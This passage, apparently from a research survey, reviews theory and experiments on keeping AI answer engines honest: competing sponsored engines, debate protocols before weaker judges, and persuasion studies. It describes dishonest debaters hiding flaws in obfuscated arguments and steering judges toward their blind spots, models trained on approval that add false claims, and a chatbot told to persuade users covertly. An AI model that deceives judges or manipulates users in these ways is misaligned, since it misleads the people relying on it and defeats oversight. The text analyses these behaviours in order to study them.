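Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two engines, and each one's utility is the patient's benefit u, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

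| Doctor's choice | Value to Engine A | Value to Engine B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | u + 0.2 | u | u + 0.1 |
| Drug B | u | u + 0.2 | u + 0.1 |
| No treatment | u | u | u |

If the doctor must choose one of the drugs, the average is u + 0.1 whichever drug is chosen. Adding a constant of −0.1 makes it match the patient's benefit exactly, so ε = 0 and the biases cancel. Collina and colleagues reason that the sponsors' interests are zero-sum because each drug has a single manufacturer, but this holds only if the doctor prescribes a drug. Nobody sponsors "no treatment", so once that is an option, the average favours treatment by 0.1. The best constant is then −0.05, which leaves the average 0.05 too high for the drugs and 0.05 too low for no treatment. Unequal weights would increase the error by favouring one drug even more.

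A third drug company with its own drug and engine would reduce ε to about 0.033. An insurer's engine that gained 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribed nothing would do better, because with weights of one third each, all three choices would come to u + 0.067 and the biases would cancel again.

### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three results, each for a different kind of user.

| What the user does | What else must hold | Most the user can lose in equilibrium |
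|---|---|---|
| Questions all the engines and draws the right conclusions | One perfectly aligned engine could have taught the user exactly which action is best | 2ε |
| Reports their own beliefs honestly in every round, then usually but not always picks the best option | The user's facts and the engines' facts overlap, so that having one set makes the other less useful | 2ε, plus terms for imperfect learning and imperfect choice |
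| Tests the engines, then uses only the best one | Nothing further | 2ε |

The proofs use the same argument. Suppose that, in any equilibrium, one company switched to a perfectly helpful engine. Under the first row's condition, the user would act the same way whichever company switched. Because no company in an equilibrium can gain by switching, the weighted average of the companies' benefits can't rise. That average is within ε of the user's benefit both before and after the switch, so the user would gain at most 2ε. The user's benefit in the equilibrium is therefore already within 2ε of what a perfectly helpful engine would provide. In the drug example with three options, the user loses at most 0.1.

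The guarantee for the user who sometimes chooses badly is very weak in practice, although it sounds the most realistic. This user picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is its estimated value and a higher λ means more reliable choices. With n actions, imperfect choice lowers the value the user gets by at most ln(n)/λ on average. Imperfect learning is the bigger problem. With three actions and a 95% chance of success, the paper's formula gives about 180 trillion rounds of conversation to bring the error in the user's estimates down to 0.1. People may learn far faster in real conversations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

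The guarantee with the fewest assumptions covers a user who tests the engines, picks one and ignores the rest, so the engines don't need to criticise one another. Competition protects the user because a company whose engine serves them badly can lose them to a rival, which will then steer them its own way. This result supports keeping a record of each engine's performance more than it supports having engines write critiques.

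Competition can also reduce the loss below the 2ε bound. Suppose either drug is worth 0.45 to patients with a mild form of the illness and no treatment is worth 0.50, but the doctor can't tell mild cases from serious ones and would otherwise treat everyone. If Engine A recommends its own drug for every patient, Engine B can win the doctor over by recommending Drug B for serious cases and no treatment for mild ones. Engine B's company gains because it earned nothing from Drug A. Engine A can only win the doctor back by being at least as accurate. The mild cases then correctly go untreated, and the loss is zero instead of 0.1.

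### Tests of the condition and the bound

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of engines matches a person better than the best single engine does. For ethical judgments, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1 mini, told to judge like an ordinary person, stood in for the user, and 100 rewordings of the same prompt stood in for the engines. For films, they used average human ratings from the MovieLens dataset as the user's interests and again used 100 reworded prompts as the engines. Compared with the best single engine, the best weighted combination reduced the mean squared error by about 52% on ETHICS and 75% on MovieLens. A plain average did worse than the best single engine on MovieLens, so the improvement there depended on the weights.

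They also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The best combination of models again came closer to a person's views than any single model did.

These results show that the condition is easier to meet than perfect alignment, but not that real engines meet it. The ETHICS and MovieLens engines were the same model given different instructions, and none had a sponsor. The tests also measured average error, while the condition limits the error for every action and every state. An engine that was accurate about everything except its sponsor's liver results could have a very low average error and still fail the condition. A looser version of the condition covers only outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or with a perfectly aligned engine.

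To check the bound, the team computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one engine. They used small tables of payoffs, two invented and one built from MovieLens ratings, with up to six engines. The user usually did better than the bound, sometimes only matched it, and never did worse. In most cases, adding a second engine produced a significant gain. But the simulated companies followed the theory's rules by construction, so the results are weak evidence of how real companies would behave.

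### Biases that do not cancel

If companies try to build aligned engines and miss in random directions, their errors should average out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many engines would be enough for this. With A actions, S states and a permitted failure probability δ, the number k has to satisfy

k > [ln(2AS) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

For three actions, ten states, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,400 engines. The formula is cautious, so fewer might be enough, but it also assumes that errors are independent, and engines from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A panel of three or five engines can't rely on random errors averaging out, so it needs owners whose interests conflict.

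When all the owners want the same thing, competition may achieve nothing. If both companies in the drug example earn 0.2 on either drug, the average favours treatment by the full 0.2, so ε doubles to 0.1 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.2. When both engines recommend drugs for everyone, each company values a treated mild case at 0.65 and an untreated one at 0.50. Neither company wants to attract the doctor with honest advice, so patients with mild cases get drugs they would be better off without.

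In a second equilibrium, both engines give honest advice. Neither company gains by giving dishonest advice, because the doctor would use the other engine. The theory can't predict which equilibrium would come about. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which calculates how well a receiver can do against a single biased sender, cautions that research on several senders shows why competition can help but also why sweeping claims about equilibria are delicate.

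Collina and colleagues also assume that every engine has the same facts. In the supplement example, Engine C's search missed the six-month trial, and better incentives wouldn't have fixed that. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) drops this assumption. Each sender sees only its own part of the truth and has only probabilities for the rest, like an academic adviser who recommends a student for a job without knowing much about the other candidates. This model is closer to a panel whose engines use different search indexes.

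### Users who cannot work out what an answer implies

Kamenica (2019), in a review of Bayesian persuasion, states that the theory is about decision-makers who understand how the information they receive was produced. A user of an answer engine would therefore have to know what the engine would have replied if the facts had been different. Few users know this about any engine, let alone about three. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the user in their model has to form correct beliefs and use every engine optimally, and that the companies' equilibrium is hard to compute even in simpler games.

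Testing the engines and picking the best one requires less of the user, who needs to know only each engine's average performance. An outside organisation could measure that, but it would have to know the right answers to its test questions, and the questions would have to resemble the ones users ask.

The companies also need to understand that they are competing. Collina and colleagues show this with another courtroom example, in which two thirds of defendants are guilty. The lawyers' interests add up to the judge's, so market alignment holds with ε = 0. But each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer arranges for half of the guilty to look innocent. The judge listens to both and still acquits half of the guilty, scoring 5/3 on average instead of the 2 that the full truth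 would give.

Today's answer engines may be in much the same position. If a company designs its engine for people who consult nothing else, competition with other engines won't have influenced the design, even if a third party later queries the engine as part of a panel. Showing the engines their rivals' answers helps, because it at least gives them something to respond to. But the company will change how it trains its engine only if panels become common enough to affect its income.

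*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) disputes another assumption, that companies commit to a rule in advance. AI advisers usually reply after seeing the relevant facts, and they can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify. The paper therefore favours a "cheap talk" model, in which advisers say whatever suits them once they know the facts. Suppose the right amount lies between 0 and 1, and the adviser wants the user to choose slightly more. The user can't trust an exact figure, so only vague statements are informative. If the adviser wants 0.01 more than the right amount, it can credibly indicate which of seven ranges contains the right amount. If it wants 0.12 more, it can indicate only whether the right amount is above or below 0.26, and the user chooses 0.63 or 0.13 accordingly.

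Collina and colleagues argue that commitment is a reasonable assumption because companies train models at great expense and then release them with fixed weights. They expect cheap talk to become more relevant as AI agents change more over time. But a company can already change an engine's behaviour without retraining it. In the flight-booking tests described earlier, a mild instruction made most models favour a sponsor's airline. The assumption of commitment is therefore least plausible where companies have something to sell.

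### Engines rewarded for approval

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different interests. One of its conditions reverses the original one by requiring each company's interests to be close to a weighted combination of the users' interests. A looser condition can also cover companies that care about how many users take a particular action, such as buying a product.

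These conditions tie a company's gains to what users do and the outcome for them. But companies may also train engines on whether users like an answer, which users decide before they know the outcome. If people prefer confident, reassuring answers, every company gains by giving them, and no weights can cancel a bias that all the companies share.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how competing for an audience affects models. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for political candidates and post about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages based on a real description, biography or article. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, chose between the messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the ones they preferred. In a variant called text feedback,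 the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked messages about new items against the source material. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful throughout.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50%. False content means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

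| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six rows. The increase was clearest for Qwen on social media, where the rate nearly tripled and barely varied when El and Zou repeated the check. In one post, the trained model raised a bombing's death toll from the reported 78 to 80. In a sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

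Other results are weaker than the paper's headline figures suggest. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the two figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. In two of the three repeated checks on Llama's sales pitches, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

The effect also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, income and education. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, and populist language in campaign messages also rose. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

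El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The training therefore made the model more persuasive to humans as well as to simulated shoppers. But the test didn't measure whether people were choosing the false descriptions in particular.

Nobody in these experiments told the audience that a message was false. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. A critic could supply that knowledge to users who lack it. A simulated shopper who learned that the product page never mentions silicone might have chosen the other pitch, and training would then have rewarded accuracy. But if companies train critics on approval too, the critics will learn to write objections that people like. Even in a zero-sum debate, where one side's gain is the other's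 loss, debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge.

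## Theory of debate before a weaker judge

Training an AI to convince a judge produces honest answers only if honest answers are the most convincing. In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues argued that having two equally able AIs debate each other could make honest answers win, even if the judge knows far less than the AIs. Later theorists have examined where this argument fails and how to fix it.

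### The debate game

Debate is a zero-sum game between two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who receive the same question. Each states an answer, and the answers can be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a set limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Nobody tells either agent to defend a false answer. An agent will lie only if it expects to win by lying. The proposal's central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and if that is true, a lying agent should expect to lose. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proposes evaluating a debate's design accordingly, by how accurate the most persuasive answer is.

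The 2018 paper illustrates the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it can find no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to decide whether a passport can arrive in time, without comparing beaches, prices and temperatures.

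The judge would be wrong to stop the debate early. A judge who stopped it after "Bali" wouldn't know about the passport, and one who stopped it after Alice's objection wouldn't know about the expedited service. Alice can't win by changing her answer to Hawaii, because that concedes that Bali beats Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, where a novice who can't evaluate the moves can still see which of two professionals won.

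### Why a weak judge could be enough

The formal support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They work out which questions this program could settle with the help of perfect debaters.

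| Statements by the debaters | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions it can answer alone | P |
| One | Questions whose answer has a proof it can check | NP |
| Two | Questions where the proof must also survive the best objection | Σ₂P |
| Up to a fixed power of the question's length | Questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

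A large sudoku is a typical NP problem, hard to solve but easy to check. PSPACE is widely believed to contain far harder problems, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can narrow a large claim to one that a weaker judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must split her total by range, and she gives 95 below 500 and 74 above. Bob knows the second figure should be 73, so he challenges it. Alice then splits that range, and Bob again picks a half with a false count. After at most ten splits, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge has only had to add a few pairs of figures and test that number. A range of a million numbers would need about 20 splits, because doubling the range adds one split.

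The result rests on several assumptions:

- Both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power.
- The judge makes no mistake on the final check.
- Every dispute shrinks to a step that the judge can check.
- Debaters can't forge the evidence they show. Two agents can't usefully debate a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin.
- The debaters have nothing to gain by agreeing on a lie.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", but they give an example of how a person might make the final check in an unfamiliar subject. Suppose both debaters accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge can then see that the free functor is unique without knowing what any of these terms mean. Informal reasoning is harder to break into such steps. A doctor's opinion may combine many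 weak pieces of evidence with a sense, built up over years, of which ones matter, and the doctor may be unable to explain that sense step by step.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019 with human debaters. The questions were physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

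Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. The team responded by making debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording by choosing whatever meaning suited them once an opponent challenged it.

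Cross-examination addresses vague wording by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment the opponent made the disputed statement, and quote the reply. The copy doesn't know what was said later in the debate, so a dishonest debater has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate to a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

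Debate doesn't help when an argument is too long for either debater to check. Under the team's rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win by producing a very long argument with a small error somewhere, even if the honest debater knew the conclusion was false. This became known as the obfuscated argument problem.

The standard example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges and says that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. Each time he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. He will almost certainly end up challenging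 a true statement and lose.

The same could happen on a panel. Suppose Engine A defends nightly use of the sleep supplement with a 100-step calculation of how the liver breaks it down. The six-month trial casts doubt on the conclusion, but Engine B can't find the faulty step. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would need to check 95 steps for a 95% chance. If Engine B argues from the trial instead, Engine A can divide the trial's statistics into 100 steps and claim that one of them must be wrong. The judge then has two long arguments, each alleged to contain an error that nobody can find.

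### Writing everything out, or giving probabilities

Doubly efficient debate, a 2023 proposal, drops the step-by-step narrowing. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), it guarantees that the honest debater needs only polynomial computation and that a dishonest one gains no advantage from exponentially more. However, debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge, which for a large piece of software means documenting how and why every part works.

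Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, if she got the direction right.

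Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate is then off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims at the next level, his error is about 1 point. Alice therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

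Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average, even if the argument is unstable. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

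Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong for her to lose the majority. If 17 were wrong, a judge who checked ten of the 66 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If she says that only 50 support it, one wrong study is enough to overturn the majority, and a judge who checked ten would have only a 20% chance of finding it.

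An argument's stability depends more on how many separate pieces must all be right than on how much evidence it has. A 100-step calculation in which every step matters is very unstable. Engine B's objection to the supplement rests mainly on one trial, but that makes it easy to examine, because the judge knows where to look. The protocol rejects some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument, where every step has to be right, and use probabilities for the rest.

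Computation is another limit, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the winning estimator may need a strategy tailored to the prover it faces.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes these last two limits with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or chooses a subclaim to debate further. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. For Bob, this guarantee holds only with high probability, because he may need many attempts to catch a lie.

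Suppose the debate has three levels, each claim splits into 99 subclaims, giving 970,299 at the bottom, and Alice has a two-thirds majority at every level. If her original claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of choosing a false subclaim at each level, and so at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a false one at the bottom. About 300 debates would expose her with 99% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better unless it uses some knowledge of how human judgments work, instead of treating each one as a yes or no from a black box.

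A developer can run hundreds of debates during training, but the user of an answer engine is waiting for a reply. The method is more practical for a panel when the dispute has only one level. Ten random checks would then usually catch a false claim about a two-thirds majority of studies.

### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is expensive, so the number of judgments matters too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits, or yes-or-no entries, a judge must read from the question and the debate. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and then checks that step's result against its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, the judge has to read at most

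log₂ s + 3

bits. A million-step calculation needs about 23, of which 20 give the location of the step and three are the check itself.

The paper's headline figure is that the judge reads around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is the minimum for any question that depends on every bit of the input. The paper's method needs more as the calculation gets longer, and would still take only 43 bits for a trillion steps. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step. An obfuscated argument would prevent a debater with limited computing power from finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited computing power, if the judge were a language model, or if the judge had to make value judgments.

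### Winning through the judge's errors

Even a short check doesn't help if the judge gets it wrong. In judge hacking, a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examined this in debates that break a claim into smaller and smaller ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris and colleagues showed a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

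Narrowing the dispute can make such errors worse, because a debater helps choose which question the judge finally decides. Suppose a judge gets 95 of 100 final questions right. If the mistakes are random, a dishonest debater benefits from them about one time in 20. But if the judge always gets the same five questions wrong, a debater who can steer towards one of them may win every time. A judge might believe, for example, that natural substances can't damage the liver. Engine A could then narrow the dispute over the supplement to whether its ingredients are natural, and answer that question truthfully.

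Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. Their suggested remedies included taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, and identifying the questions that people can't judge confidently. Voudouris and colleagues argue that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all five share the belief about natural substances, the majority will be wrong too, and adding more judges like them won't help.

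Most users would judge a panel's disputes without help. A model could judge for them, but if millions of people rely on the same one, its blind spots become valuable to companies that make answer engines. A company could find these blind spots by trial and error and train its engine to exploit them. It might even do this without noticing, by rewarding the engine for winning disputes.

### What carries over to a panel

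In the panel described earlier, as in debate, engines commit to their answers first, and critics quote the passage they dispute and can bring in missing facts. The panel could also cross-examine engines, which is easier than cross-examining people because software can be copied. For example, it could ask a fresh copy of Engine A what dose its answer assumed, without mentioning the dispute, and show the reply if it contradicted Engine A's later defence.

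The complexity results transfer less well, because they depend on a long exchange. A panel that collects answers and then allows one critique and one reply would end with Bob's point about expedited passports. If that service had been suspended, Alice would have no turn left to mention it. More rounds would help, but they would also give engines more chances to wear the user down or influence one another.

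Debate theory also depends on what makes the agents opponents. Nobody assigns sides in the original game or on a panel, but in the game an agent's only goal is to win. On a panel, an engine's owner may care more about sales than about winning, and, as in the economic models, owners who want the same thing may not challenge one another's omissions. For a similar reason, Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of rewarding both agents for apparent honesty. Two agents that can both win could agree on lies that sound consistent.

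Engines can also agree on a falsehood without any such motive. If they share an error, more rounds of debate won't produce an objection to it. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that an optimal debater finds any winning objection that exists.

Irving and colleagues want the debaters closely matched in strength, because a much stronger debater could lie in ways its opponent can't refute, so they have one model debate itself. But engines different enough to avoid sharing every error will usually differ in strength too, and the weakest may have the missing evidence and still be unable to challenge the strongest.

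Adding a third engine takes the panel further from the theory. The third engine may know something the other two don't, but any two engines can also side against the other. Irving and colleagues note that games with more than two players are harder to analyse and to train for. They do see one benefit in using a different agent at each step, because a later agent has no reason to defend an earlier one's mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether a third debater would reduce how much the judge must read.

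### Questions without an agreed answer

All the protocols above assume that the judge's final verdict can be right or wrong. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions with one clearly right answer, but while preparing arguments for supposedly wrong answers, they found that several promising questions were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for another answer.

Questions about values often have this problem even when the wording is precise. Suppose a user asks whether the government should ban the sleep supplement. A panel can correct a false statement about the liver trial, but two people who accept the same 6% and 1% figures may still disagree because one cares more about preventing harm and the other about letting adults choose. The judge may find one side's argument more appealing, but nothing in the theory makes that side correct.

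*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a broader basis for trusting debate, which is the assumption that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. That explanation may itself be bad, in which case there must be an explanation of why, and so on. The assumption does not refer to proofs or calculations, so it could in principle cover moral arguments. But the essay acknowledges that a clever AI might be able to argue people out of almost anything, and that we have no independent way to tell real refutations from fake ones.

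Experiments can't easily fill the gap, because researchers have no known answer to score the judges against. Irving and colleagues suggested studying questions on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and checking whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer. This would work only where researchers can agree on what counts as bias.

Some of these questions may be best left without a winner. Irving and colleagues would let an agent argue that a question is too hard to settle, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. The opponent could defeat this by naming an advantage of Bali that, in the judge's view, no advantage of Alaska offsets. A panel could similarly leave an objection open and show the user which disagreements are about facts and which are about priorities. The judge has to be strict about when to allow this, because if pleading uncertainty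 always wins, engines will plead it on questions they could have answered.

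## Experiments on people advised by a single AI

A panel of answer engines is worth running only if a single engine can mislead people without their noticing. In most experiments on this, a single AI argues for a position, and researchers compare people's beliefs before and after.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Paid online volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

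Relative to that group, randomly chosen crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models moved it by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points. In a separate test, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

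The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. When the researchers then limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters', its lead fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

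The same limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the average shift in opinion (R² = 0.89). The claims are therefore a likely cause, but the limit changed length, speed and content together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A panel could therefore cap the length of answers as well as replies. This would mainly help the critic, because a dozen claims are easier to dispute than 37. A capped engine could still do harm, since the restricted AI moved opinion about as far as the coached debaters did.

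The volunteers were poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated (r = 0.05) to the share of that persuader's claims that were false. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### More persuasive, less accurate

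*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, although an engine that persuades by making many claims could in principle make only true ones. The study covered 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

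Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. The table shows what happened when the team changed a model's instructions or training, or compared two versions of it.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025) |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion | +2.3 | −2.2 |
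| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent information | No clear change | −2.5 |

The second method needs little computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

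The team estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Conversations in those settings averaged 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or six or seven false claims per conversation. Conversations in the average condition had 5.6 checkable claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim.

This trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy helps a panel, because a false statement is the easiest fault for a critic to find and prove. If companies could make engines more persuasive without making them less accurate, critics could object only to omissions and framing, and would have to argue about what the user should have been told.

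But the false claims may not be what persuades people. Llama made more false claims when told to invent information, but it was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't predict persuasion once the team had accounted for the total number of claims. They look more like a by-product of making many claims. If a critic strikes out six false claims out of 22, most of the persuasive effect could remain, unless the user takes those six as a reason to doubt the other 16.

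The loss of accuracy also comes from trying to persuade, and people who just ask an AI about politics can learn from it. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that talking to an AI strengthened true beliefs and weakened false ones as much as searching the web did. A panel that flagged most ordinary answers would therefore do harm.

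### Persuasion in everyday use

In all the persuasion experiments above, researchers paid people to discuss the topic on which the AI was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the AI has to wait for a chance to bring the topic up. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters first used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of this second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

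Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations. The one conversation with open persuasion moved support by 21 percentage points and the scale by 0.36 standard deviations.

One reason is that the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four users in ten never encountered the argument, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. But scarcity wasn't the only reason, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Another reason is that the mentions were brief. The sentences about basic income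 came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The difference in timing somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. Most of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had gone within months, so 21 points is better read as a peak than as a lasting change.

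The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were only 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but they give a company some reason not to attempt covert persuasion.

These results are reassuring about an engine that tries to steer its users' politics, but less reassuring about the sleep supplement. Someone who asks whether the supplement is safe has already raised the subject, so Engine A doesn't have to bring it up. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books, people had likewise come to choose a book, and the chatbot had a large effect. An engine doesn't need a long conversation to influence users, either. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found this effect with the summaries that appear with search results. It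 suggests that a summary can act as an anchor because it is often the first thing on the page.

### Whether people learn to discount a bad adviser

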